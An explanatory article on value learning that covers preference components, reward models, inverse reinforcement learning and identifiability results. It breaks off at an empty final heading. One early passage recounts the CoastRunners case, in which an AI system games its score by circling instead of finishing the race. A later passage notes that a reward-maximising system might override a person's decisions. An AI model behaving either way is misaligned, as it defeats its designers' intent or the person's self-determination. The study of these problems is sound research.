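# Identifying the components of human preference for value learning in AI systems

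## What are the components of a preference, and why would an AI need them?

A preference, to follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy closely, is a comparative evaluation that a person makes from their own point of view, such as tea over coffee or a short commute over a large garden. Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to have an AI system infer what people want from their choices, ratings or words, instead of working towards a goal its designers fixed in advance. Many researchers in this area split a preference into components, or parts that they can describe and estimate separately. They do not all split it in the same way, and the word "component" has had at least five meanings.

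Researchers want AI systems to learn goals because goals are hard to write down. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the example of an AI system playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its designers wanted it to race, but they specified its goal as a high score. The system found a bug that gave it a high score for crashing round in circles, and it never finished the course.

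### Preferences, rewards and policies

Economists and philosophers often represent preferences with a utility function, which gives each whole outcome a number so that a person prefers A to B exactly when u(A) is greater than u(B). Any numbers that keep the order will do, so 2 and 1 carry the same information as 200 and 7. Measuring how much more someone likes A takes stronger assumptions, and the usual method is to look at choices between lotteries. Some preferences fit no utility function. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers can reproduce the pattern.

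AI researchers mostly work with a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number for how much someone wants it. A navigation system might score each minute on the road as −1 and a collision as −500, then add up the scores over the journey. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation it could meet. Reinforcement learning methods use trial and error to find a policy that collects a lot of reward. In reinforcement learning, "value" also means an estimate of future reward, and Lambert warns in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, that researchers often confuse this meaning with the moral one in their papers. In "value learning", the word covers whatever people want, moral or not.

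### Two sources of evidence

Behaviour is one source of evidence about what people want. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which is to find the reward function that an agent is maximising, given its optimal behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, starts with a reward function and finds a policy. In IRL, an observer who sees a commuter take the slower, tree-lined road every morning might infer that the commuter will accept a longer trip for the trees. The main difficulty, which Ng and Russell recognised, is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For instance, a function that scores everything zero makes any behaviour optimal. They suggested choosing the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives, and acknowledged that this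 was a heuristic.

The other main source is direct comparison, which is how developers train most chatbots on human judgement. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks one. In Lambert's example, the answers are short poems about an optimistic goldfish from two different chatbots, and choosing between them is a matter of taste. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that comparisons are practical because ideal answers are expensive and tiring to write, and people are often better at choosing between two answers than at producing one.

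Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that reads an answer and puts out a single score. The usual bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

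where σ is the logistic function, a curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the person will pick A about 73 times in 100. Only the gap counts, as Lambert points out: scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction. Training runs the formula in reverse. It adjusts the network until the choices that people really made come out as probable as possible. A further round of training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly, and the whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

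The Bradley–Terry formula is a behavioural model, an assumed rule for how wants produce choices. It assumes that people tend to pick what they like better and make more mistakes when they like the options almost equally. IRL also needs such a rule, and Ng and Russell's version assumes that the agent makes no mistakes.

A single score per answer also combines many factors. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among them, along with the culture of the person judging and the interface they used. Someone who picks the longer of two answers may want the detail or may take length as a sign of care, and their click doesn't show which.

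### What "component" has meant

A single choice can reflect more than one motive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing. Had there also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. She likes apples equally in both cases, but her choice also depends on her reluctance to take the last piece of fruit. A host who concluded that she would rather go without fruit would be wrong. Researchers who want to separate such motives have used quite different approaches.

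Armstrong and Mindermann separate what a person wants, represented by a reward function, from the planner, which turns that reward function into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. For example, a man who wants to be on time arrives late because he always underestimates the drive. His lateness comes from his planner, not from what he wants. An AI system that mistook the lateness for something he wanted would try to make him late more often. Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that an observer cannot identify the reward function and the planner from behaviour alone, even by favouring simple explanations.

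Much of the engineering literature means something else by the word: a feature together with its weight. A feature is a property on which a preference may depend, such as the rent of a flat or the light in its kitchen, and the weight is how much that property counts. In the simplest version the total score is a weighted sum,

$$r = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_K\phi_K$$

where each φ is a feature and each w its weight. If a flat-hunter puts a weight of 3 on each point of brightness and −1 on each ten minutes of travel, one extra point of brightness makes up for half an hour on the train. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled an expert as someone who maximises a sum of this kind over known features. They had tasks like driving in mind, where a good driver balances several aims and would struggle to write down the exchange rates.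 The same form turns up in current work on chatbots. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), all users share a set of basic scores for styles such as conciseness or formality, and each user has their own weights on them.

Unlike features, which belong to the options or at least to the analyst's description of them, a partial preference is part of a person's own thinking. It is a comparison they make within a mental model while holding everything else constant. For example, a woman with a job offer abroad might imagine an ordinary Sunday with her parents an hour away, then the same Sunday with them a flight away, and prefer the first. She may still take the job, but she has made the comparison even if her behaviour never shows it. Some researchers therefore hope that partial preferences can provide information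 about what people value that behaviour cannot.

A system that learns from many people at once may divide preference into what they share and what is particular to each person. Nearly every diner wants the waiter to bring the right dish, for example, but only some want him to chat. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) model each user's weights as a population term plus a personal deviation, $w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$, and fit the two together. They then set every deviation to zero to measure what the personal term contributed. On two real datasets of choices between chatbot answers, it did not reliably improve prediction, although the method did recover personal tastes that the researchers had planted in artificial data. People's tastes in chatbot answers may really be that similar, or their differences may take a form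 that this model misses.

Finally, people have meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how to weigh them. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes she did not has a first-order preference for the cigarette and a meta-preference against wanting it. A shopping assistant that learned only from her purchases would never learn about the meta-preference.

These ways of dividing up a preference overlap. The smoker's craving is a large weight on a feature of cigarettes. It may also set her apart from most people, and she has a meta-preference about it. A researcher could equally model it as a bias in her planner that keeps her from getting what she wants. The choice of description matters because under one an AI system should bring her cigarettes, and under another it should help her stop smoking.

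### Why not simply copy people?

An AI can imitate people without identifying the components of their preferences. Developers collect examples of situations and what people did in them, train a network to predict the action, and let it act on its predictions. Sun and van der Schaar describe the early stages of language-model training this way, and those stages work very well.

Copying a person's behavior is difficult in new situations. A record of how someone drives on dry roads doesn't cover flooded ones, but a system that knows how the driver weighs speed against safety can work out what to do there. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell, who called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The argument has limits, because the system learned these priorities from driving on dry roads, and the driver might weigh speed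 and safety differently in a flood.

Even in familiar tasks, the errors of a system that copies human behaviour can compound. One mistake can put it in a situation that no human demonstrated, where it has nothing to imitate and is likely to make another. Sun and van der Schaar restate a known bound, under which the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length, so a task twice as long may bring four times as many. The same line of work also offers a remedy that involves no reward function. If the system can practise while an expert supplies the right action in each situation it reaches, the expected number of mistakes grows only linearly. Compounding error is therefore a good reason to avoid naive copying, but a weaker reason to break preferences into components.

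The argument from human mistakes is stronger. A system that perfectly copies the man who underestimates the drive will be late as often as he is, but one that has learned he wants to be on time can leave earlier. Armstrong and Mindermann list the need to outperform humans among the usual reasons for learning a reward instead of a policy. This works only if the planner is roughly right. Many IRL methods assume that people choose well apart from random noise, so if the man makes the same error every day, these methods will infer that he wants to be late.

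Splitting a reward into named parts also lets a person inspect it, notice that length counts for far too much, and object before any chatbot trains on it. An ordinary reward model allows little inspection because it is a large network that outputs a single number. Eldagla and colleagues built their decomposition because what a reward model encodes determines which behaviour training will encourage, and a single score cannot show which of the model's values a population shares.

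### Are the parts there to find?

All of this assumes that a preference has parts before anyone looks for them, which some psychologists and philosophers doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one view on which people construct an overall preference when asked for it, influenced by the wording and the setting, and their preferences about single aspects are often rationalisations after the fact. Much of people's taste in food, for example, comes from habit rather than from weighing qualities. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that reasons have no weights until a person assigns them by deciding. If so, an AI system that asks the flat-hunter how much light matters against rent is helping to create the number it records. Lambert reports that some behavioural economists go further and treat preference itself as more of a measuring tool than something people have.

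The doubt has a mathematical counterpart, which Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge in their own model. Suppose a user's reward is 2 × brevity + 1 × formality. Another analyst could use the sum and difference of those qualities to write the same reward as 1.5 × (brevity + formality) + 0.5 × (brevity − formality). Both versions give every answer the same score, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. The total reward is identifiable, meaning that the data and assumptions determine it, but the separate components are not. This doesn't affect prediction, but it matters when someone edits a component. An engineer who deletes the second component is left with 2 × brevity in the first version and 1.5 × brevity + 1.5 × formality in the second, so a chatbot trained on the first would not be rewarded for formality.

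## Can behaviour alone separate what people want from how they err?

In the example of brevity and formality, the data determined the total reward but not how it divided into parts. If the observer must also allow for mistakes, the data no longer determine even the total, because almost any change in what a person is assumed to want can be offset by a change in the mistakes they are assumed to make. Armstrong and Mindermann formalised this in 2018.

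### Any reward fits any behaviour

The setting is generous to the observer. A person moves through a set of situations and takes one action in each. The observer knows how the world works and the person's whole policy π, including what she would do in situations that never come up, so watching her would teach the observer nothing more.

The observer's task is to explain the policy with a pair (p, R). R is a reward function with a value between −1 and 1 for every combination of situation and action, and p is a planner, treated as a function that takes in any reward function and puts out a policy. The pair is compatible with the person's behaviour when

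$$p(R) = \pi$$

Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π for every reward function. Someone who behaves like a devoted parent could therefore have any reward function, even one that gives the highest reward for the child's misery, if her planner is strange enough.

Researchers already knew of other ambiguities in IRL. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, which is harmless. Others disappear if the observer can watch an optimal agent in enough different environments. More watching cannot help here, because π already covers every situation. To work out how probable a policy is under a given reward, the observer has to average over planners,

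$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

and behaviour does not supply P(p), the probability of each planner before any evidence comes in. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as an instance of Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

### What the ignorance costs

An AI system that doesn't know someone's reward function might still try to hedge. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a limit on hedging from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studied agents with faulty reward signals, such as a household robot that gets a high reading whenever it stands in the shower. Human behaviour is similar to a faulty reward signal because, without assumptions about the planner, it could bear any relation to the true reward.

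The regret of a policy is the reward it misses compared with the best policy available. Whatever policy the AI system follows,

$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\pi_{AI}, R) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Under some reward function that the system cannot rule out, its regret is at least half the worst regret any policy could have.

The proof scales rewards from 0 to 1 and pairs each reward function R with its mirror image, 1 − R. Over t steps, a policy that collects G under R collects t − G under the mirror image. For the R with the widest gap between the best possible total, M, and the worst, m, the system's regret is M − G. Under the mirror image, the best possible total is t − m, so the regret is (t − m) − (t − G), which equals G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret possible, so at least one of them is at least half of that.

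*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates a bound of this kind with two states. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for every step in room A and another gives 1 for every step in room B. Over ten steps, a system that stays in A gets ten under the first function and zero under the second. A system that alternates gets five under either, and no policy has a better worst case, but the system could alternate without having learned anything about the person it serves.

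As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, this is unsurprising. If every kind of corruption is possible, the signal has no connection with the truth. They conclude that researchers should state how the signal and the truth are related.

### Four explanations of an evening in front of the television

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three very simple rival pairs, which they call degenerate, to address the worry that any sensible observer would discard all the rivals as contrived. Suppose that Ana can either watch television or join her friends at a café round the corner, and that she watches television every evening. The table compares the degenerate pairs with one that her friends might suggest.

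| Planner | Reward for television | Reward for friends | Best help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does what Ana does, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | None, since all outcomes are equally good |
| Greedy: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Keep her evenings free for television |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Get rid of the television |
| Effort-averse: takes 0.9 off anything outside the house, then picks the higher result | 0.2 | 1 | Get her out of the door, or bring her friends round |

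All four predict exactly what Ana does. For example, the effort-averse planner compares 0.2 for television with 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for the café, and stays in.

Three degenerate pairs of a planner and a reward function fit any policy π. The indifferent pair is $(p_\pi, 0)$, where $p_\pi$ always outputs π and the reward is zero everywhere. The greedy pair is $(p_g, R_\pi)$, where $R_\pi$ gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The anti-greedy pair, $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$, reverses the signs of both.

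Any other pair of planner and reward also has a sign-flipped version that predicts the same behaviour. The planner −p reverses the sign of every reward and then does what p would do, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two reversals cancel. In the flipped version of the effort-averse pair, television scores −0.2 and friends score −1. It predicts the same evenings on the sofa, but an AI system that maximised those rewards would keep Ana's friends away.

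The greedy pair could explain one habit, since Ana may simply love television, but it is absurd as an account of everything she does. On the day she locks herself out, $R_\pi$ assigns the maximum reward to leaving her keys on the table.

Suppose Ana's friends ring the bell one evening and she switches the television off. The effort-averse pair predicts this, because nobody has to leave the house and friends now score 1 against television's 0.2. The pairs that use the indifferent planner or $R_\pi$ predict it too, because each of these contains Ana's whole policy, including what she does when the bell rings. Her choice therefore doesn't favour the effort-averse pair. That pair would have been a good basis for guessing if an observer had seen only her evenings alone, but once the observer knows the full policy, all the pairs make the same predictions.

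Even a correct account of what a person wants and how she errs would not settle how far a system should go in helping her. Armstrong and Mindermann point out in an appendix that if a person is less than fully rational, a system that maximises her reward gains by overriding her decisions. For example, it might force Ana to go to the café every night. They note that their formalism does not yet account for self-determination.

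### Why simplicity does not remove them

Many theories often fit the same data, and scientists lean towards the simpler ones. The most general way to formalise this is to measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. The degenerate pairs are very simple by this measure.

In any compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, and a few short instructions then turn the policy into a degenerate pair. The indifferent pair has a planner that returns the policy whatever its input, and a reward of zero. The greedy pair has a reward function that returns 1 when an action matches the policy and 0 otherwise, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward, which takes one loop in most programming languages. If these steps never add more than c bits to a program, each degenerate pair is at most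 c bits longer than the simplest compatible pair. For example, if the simplest pair took 1,000,000 bits and c were 200, no degenerate pair would need more than 1,000,200 bits. Reversing two signs also adds very little code, so every pair has almost the same complexity as its sign-flipped version.

The other half of the argument is that a reasonable pair, one that fits human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, is much longer than the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann's main reason is that such a pair has to contain many facts about bias. In a well-known anchoring experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how large that effect is, for whom, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because people never err under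 the indifferent and greedy pairs and always err under the anti-greedy pair.

Judgements about bias also vary, so anyone who calls a pair reasonable has to specify whose judgements it follows. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite work on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, in which participants disagreed about the rational choice and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, they cite people's failure, after thousands of years of trying, to find a simple rule for inferring what people want from their behaviour.

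### How much of this is proved?

Theorem 1 and the regret bound hold for any programming language. The simplicity results for the degenerate and sign-flipped pairs hold only for languages in which the building steps are short. Someone could design a language that encodes the reasonable pair as "0" and makes every other pair enormously long. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, though ordinary ones seem to qualify. The claim that reasonable pairs are more complex is only a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with what they describe as mostly qualitative arguments. A formal argument would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and finding one would come close to solving the original problem.

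The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Every degenerate pair contains the policy, and a program has to produce that policy somehow. Perhaps the shortest way to produce Ana's behaviour is to write down what she wants and how she plans, because something like that happens in her head. The reasonable pair would then be the shortest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they would contain it. The proofs don't rule this out. Even a slight difference would matter, because in the standard formal version of Occam's razor each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability. If the reasonable pair were ten bits shorter than its rival, it would be about a thousand times as probable.

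This objection shows that the case is incomplete, but it relies on strong assumptions. The shortest program for human behaviour would have to divide neatly into wants and planning, and a brain that evolved piecemeal may not divide that way. It would also have to separate taste from bias where people do, and nobody has found a short procedure that does this. The sign-flipped twin is a further problem because which twin is a few bits shorter may depend on whether the programming language has a built-in command for maximising rewards or for minimising costs, which is a poor reason to favour what Ana wants over its opposite.

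Counting computing time as well as length, because brains are finite and have to act quickly, does not rule out the indifferent pair, which runs as fast as the policy itself. The greedy pair is slower, because its planner has to run the policy once for every available action to find the one that scores 1. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way to avoid this by letting the planner read the reward function's program, find the policy inside it and run that once. Another proposal, requiring planners and rewards to have similar complexity, excludes all three degenerate pairs, but a pair that acts as the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the rest could still meet the requirement.

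A referee for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS objected that a proof about simplicity in Armstrong and Mindermann's draft rested on a strong, unjustified assumption about the complexity of reasonable pairs, with a constant apparently chosen to make the proof work. The referee found their reply convincing and raised the score, and the published paper has a conjecture where the draft had a theorem. The same referee said the regret bound added little to what Everitt and colleagues had already proved. That criticism is fair, but the argument about simplicity is new.

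Another referee complained that the paper involved no human subjects and that existing methods perform well despite the ambiguity. Experiments couldn't overturn Theorem 1, which already assumes that the observer knows the behaviour completely. The objection about performance is stronger, because assuming a planner that is nearly right for a particular task may do little harm in that task.

Another objection is that the argument, if it worked, would also count against Occam's razor in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the result, answers with the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist who adopted this theory would lose nothing in practice, because it makes the same predictions as general relativity. Two explanations of a person's behaviour can also make identical predictions,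 but they give an AI system different things to maximise. A commenter on the post imagines a system that decides a man drinks coffee only because of some limitation, and helps him to stop. By the same method, the system could decide that his failure to try heroin is the mistake, since he would want more once he had tried it.

### Where could normative assumptions come from?

This does not make value learning impossible, but an observer needs a premise about what counts as a want or a mistake, and observation cannot supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a premise a normative assumption. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, insists that the result is neither irrelevant nor a form of radical scepticism. Even the weak assumption that people are at least slightly better than chance at getting what they want rules out the anti-greedy pair.

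*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's patience, rewards and beliefs all at once. Economists therefore assume some of these in order to infer others. If an analyst can take the reward as known, for example that a player who is serving wants to win the game, the player's choices become evidence about their beliefs.

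A more ambitious premise is that people learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person's average shortfall from the best available behaviour shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then do nearly as well as the person by guessing that the person's most recent action is best. The paper also proves that this premise cannot guarantee that the observer will recover the full reward function, however long they watch. If Ana has watched television for twenty years, the method would conclude that television is best for her. That is sensible if she has learned from experience and wrong if she is stuck in a habit, and the normative assumption is the choice between those two readings.

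Researchers can also supply the premise as labelled examples. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) respond to the impossibility result by training a network on behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. The network learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a model of the planner. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations showed only gestures towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed about 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards, while methods that imitate the demonstrations made no progress. In a simpler reaching task, the network worked even with demonstrations aimed at the wrong place, as long as the error was consistent enough to correct.

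Labels can therefore overcome errors that would defeat a method that assumes competence, but many labels are needed. With harder demonstrations of the pick-and-place task, the figure fell from 78% to 2% when Schwarzer and colleagues cut the training set from 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each to 80 tasks with 100 each. The labels were also guaranteed to be correct because they came from a simulator with known rewards. Nobody has such labels for Ana's evenings, and writing them would mean deciding what she wants.

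People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reason that since their theorem applies to human observers too, people must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observation. An AI system might borrow these assumptions. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labels, such as "anchoring is a bias", teach the system roughly what counts as a want or a mistake. It can then use psychology papers and novels as information about both. Without those labels, it could treat such texts only as more human behaviour. In a talk, Armstrong guessed that the first 2% of the work might be the hardest.

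In the pessimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are not enough to teach a system to tell preferences from biases. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias or racial bias. A system could classify every labelled example correctly and still misclassify new ones, and making it more intelligent would not fix this. Programmers could keep correcting the errors, but each correction would add their own values to the system.

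In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests looking at where people's actions differ from what they approve of, which might reduce the number of labels. If Ana says she approves of evenings out but stays in, she may have a bias, or she may be giving the answer that sounds respectable. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in language models. It estimated their preferences and decision errors from their answers to questions, then used the estimates to predict their play in economic games. In every game, all the models earned more for themselves than predicted. The gap alone doesn't show whether their answers or their play came closer to their preferences.

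Another option is to examine the person's reasoning as well as their behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be relying on his confident manner. Both explanations predict the same call but involve different calculations, so someone who could read Alice's calculations might be able to tell which explanation was true. They would still need to know which part of the calculation represented winning, which is one reason for the later interest in mental models.

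Language models make the optimistic scenario easier to try, since they train on the kind of text that Armstrong hoped to make usable. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2024) tested several models on 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the option that paid more on average, but 0.48 with the choices people actually made. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o came closer to what the humans had chosen.

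The models did much better at the reverse task, inferring what someone likes from what they chose. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human judges. To explain the contrast, Liu and colleagues cite earlier psychological research, which found that people also interpret others as if they chose rationally. This suggests that a language model can pick up the assumptions people share, along with their habit of overlooking mistakes. Human agreement is therefore weak evidence that a judgement about someone's wants is correct, because a shared error would also produce agreement.

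The models in that study are now old. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that newer reasoning models still maximise expected gains when they have no other instructions, but it tested the models' own choices, which are only indirect evidence of how they interpret people. To help Ana, an AI system would need to recognise when she makes a mistake, but a model that assumes people choose well would tend to infer that she likes television.

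## What can be recovered once a model of human choice is assumed?

An observer who assumes nothing about how people choose can fit any reward function to any behaviour. Most IRL methods therefore assume a behavioural model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows what an observer can recover under the three most common models, and how wrong each model can be before the inferred reward function is wrong too.

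### Three models of choice

The simplest model, optimality, assumes that people always take an action with the highest value. The value of action a in situation s, written Q*(s, a), is the reward for taking it plus the reward a person could collect afterwards by choosing as well as possible. Later rewards count for less. With a discount rate γ of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its size, and a reward two steps away for 81%.

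The Boltzmann-rational model adds noise:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. With two options and a β of 1, the formula is the same as the Bradley–Terry model. If tea is worth 2 and coffee 1, the person picks tea about 73% of the time when β is 1 and about 95% of the time when β is 3. As β approaches zero, the chance of picking tea approaches 50%.

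The maximum causal entropy model assumes that a person maximises reward plus a bonus, with weight α, for keeping her behaviour random. Skalse and Abate suggest that this assumption makes sense because people who expect to make mistakes avoid plans that leave no room for them. For example, a traveller may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several changes, because one missed connection would ruin the faster route.

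Suppose one station has a single train worth 1.5 and another has three trains worth 1 each. In the Boltzmann model, a station's value is the value of its best train, so the first station ranks higher. In the maximum causal entropy model, with α set to 1 and no discounting, a station's value is the logarithm of the sum of $e^{Q}$ over its trains. The first station is still worth 1.5, but the second is worth about 2.1 and ranks higher, because missing one train matters less there.

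### What each model cannot detect

Even with a correct model and unlimited data, the reward function is only partially identifiable, which means behaviour can only narrow it down to a set of candidates. The set is largest under the optimality model. If a woman always drinks tea, an observer using this model learns that she likes tea best, but not whether she prefers coffee to water. The observer cannot detect any change to the reward function that keeps the best actions the same in every situation.

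Under the Boltzmann model, a person's mistakes reveal how she ranks the options she likes less. If she picks tea 70 times in 100, coffee 25 times and water 5 times, the model implies that she prefers coffee to water, and by how much. Skalse and Abate proved that, under both the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, only two kinds of change to the reward function, and combinations of them, leave a person's choices the same.

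One kind of change to a reward function moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Suppose a bus is late half the time. A man who gets a reward of 4 when it is on time and 0 when it is late expects an average of 2 from taking it. Another man who gets 0 when it is on time and 4 when it is late also expects 2. They will take the bus equally often, although the second man prefers it to be late.

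The other kind is potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps. It assigns a number Φ to each situation and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose Ravi can go straight home from work or stop at the swimming pool on the way, and his discount rate is 0.5. Setting Φ to 10 at the pool and 0 elsewhere adds 5 to the reward for going to the pool and subtracts 10 from the reward for going home from the pool.

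| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Work to home | 2 | 2 |
| Work to pool | 1 | 6 |
| Pool to home | 4 | −6 |
| Total via the pool, γ = 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 | 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 3 |
| Total via the pool, γ = 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 | 6 − 0.9 × 6 = 0.6 |

At Ravi's own discount rate, the pool is worth 3 and going straight home is worth 2 under both reward functions, so he will stop at the pool equally often under either. But under the original function he mildly likes the pool and loves coming home afterwards, while under the shaped one he loves the pool and hates the journey home.

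### When the ambiguity matters

If an AI system only has to plan Ravi's evenings as they are now, it doesn't matter which reward function it learns. Skalse and Abate proved that under the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, every candidate ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward function, as long as the environment and the discount rate stay the same. Under the optimality model, the candidates share the same best policies but usually rank the rest differently. That may be a problem if the system can't use the best policy and has to choose another.

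The guarantee fails when the discount rate changes. Suppose the system plans more patiently than Ravi does, with a rate of 0.9. Under the original reward function, it should take him to the pool, which scores 4.6 against 2 for going straight home. Under the shaped one, it should take him straight home, because the pool now scores only 0.6. If the shaping is larger, a much smaller change in the rate can reverse the advice. With Φ at 200 instead of 10, moving the rate from 0.5 to 0.51 is enough.

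Two reward functions that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour in another, because behaviour depends on the average reward over an action's possible results. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent walks on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function might give 1 for each of these results, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour on the slippery grid. On dry ground, where every step goes straight, the first function still gives 1 for a step to the right, but the second gives −1.

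Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, the greatest possible distance. A small distance guarantees a small loss from maximising the wrong function, while a large distance means that the loss can be large. For any observed behaviour, even a slight change in the discount rate or the environment leaves some of the reward functions that fit it at a distance of 1 from each other. This weakens one of the main reasons for learning rewards instead of copying people, that rewards should carry over to new situations. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work showing that combining observations of people in several environments reduces the ambiguity, at least when the reward depends only on the situation and the action.

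### How wrong can the model be?

These results assume that the behavioural model is correct, but no simple formula fully describes how people choose. Skalse and Abate therefore also derived exact conditions under which an observer with the wrong model still correctly identifies the best policies or the ranking of policies.

| Model | What it recovers if correct | Errors it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
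| Optimal | The best policies | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | The full ranking of policies | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | The full ranking of policies | A wrong α |

A wrong β does little harm because it only scales all the rewards by the same factor. If the observer needs only the best policies, the Boltzmann model also works for any pattern of mistakes, as long as the person takes every action occasionally and the best action most often. This covers random slips but not a bias that makes the person usually choose the wrong action, as with the man who always underestimates the drive.

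Under all three models, an observer who assumes the wrong discount rate can infer the wrong rewards. Suppose the observer assumes Ravi's rate is 0.9 when it is really 0.5. A reward of −6 for going to the pool and 10 for getting home from it would explain his behaviour perfectly, because −6 + 0.9 × 10 = 3. But the pool would be worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1 at Ravi's real discount rate, so with these rewards he should never go there.

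Errors about the environment are as damaging as errors about the discount rate. An observer who thinks that dry ground is slippery could watch someone walk steadily to the right and infer a reward function that punishes moving straight right. However small either kind of error is, it is impossible to guarantee that the distance between the true and inferred rewards will be below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as very large. They found the result for the discount rate surprising because researchers often choose the rate fairly arbitrarily and it is hard to tell afterwards which rate a person used.

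Small errors in the record of behaviour can matter as well. A woman who slightly prefers tea might choose it 501 times in 1,000, and one who slightly prefers coffee might choose tea 499 times, so people with opposite preferences can behave almost identically. Skalse and Abate proved that every model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward has this problem. Excluding reward functions with very small values doesn't solve it, because potential shaping can make the values large without changing behaviour.

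These worst-case results prove that a badly wrong reward function can fit the data, but not that a learning method would choose it. A method that favours simple explanations might never arrive at −6 and 10 for Ravi's trip to the pool. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidates can remove some of the ambiguity. For example, if only one step in the environment carries a reward, no two candidates differ by potential shaping. However, the observer would have to know that the person's real preferences have this form, which is another assumption about people that may be impossible to learn from behaviour.

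### Building the biases in

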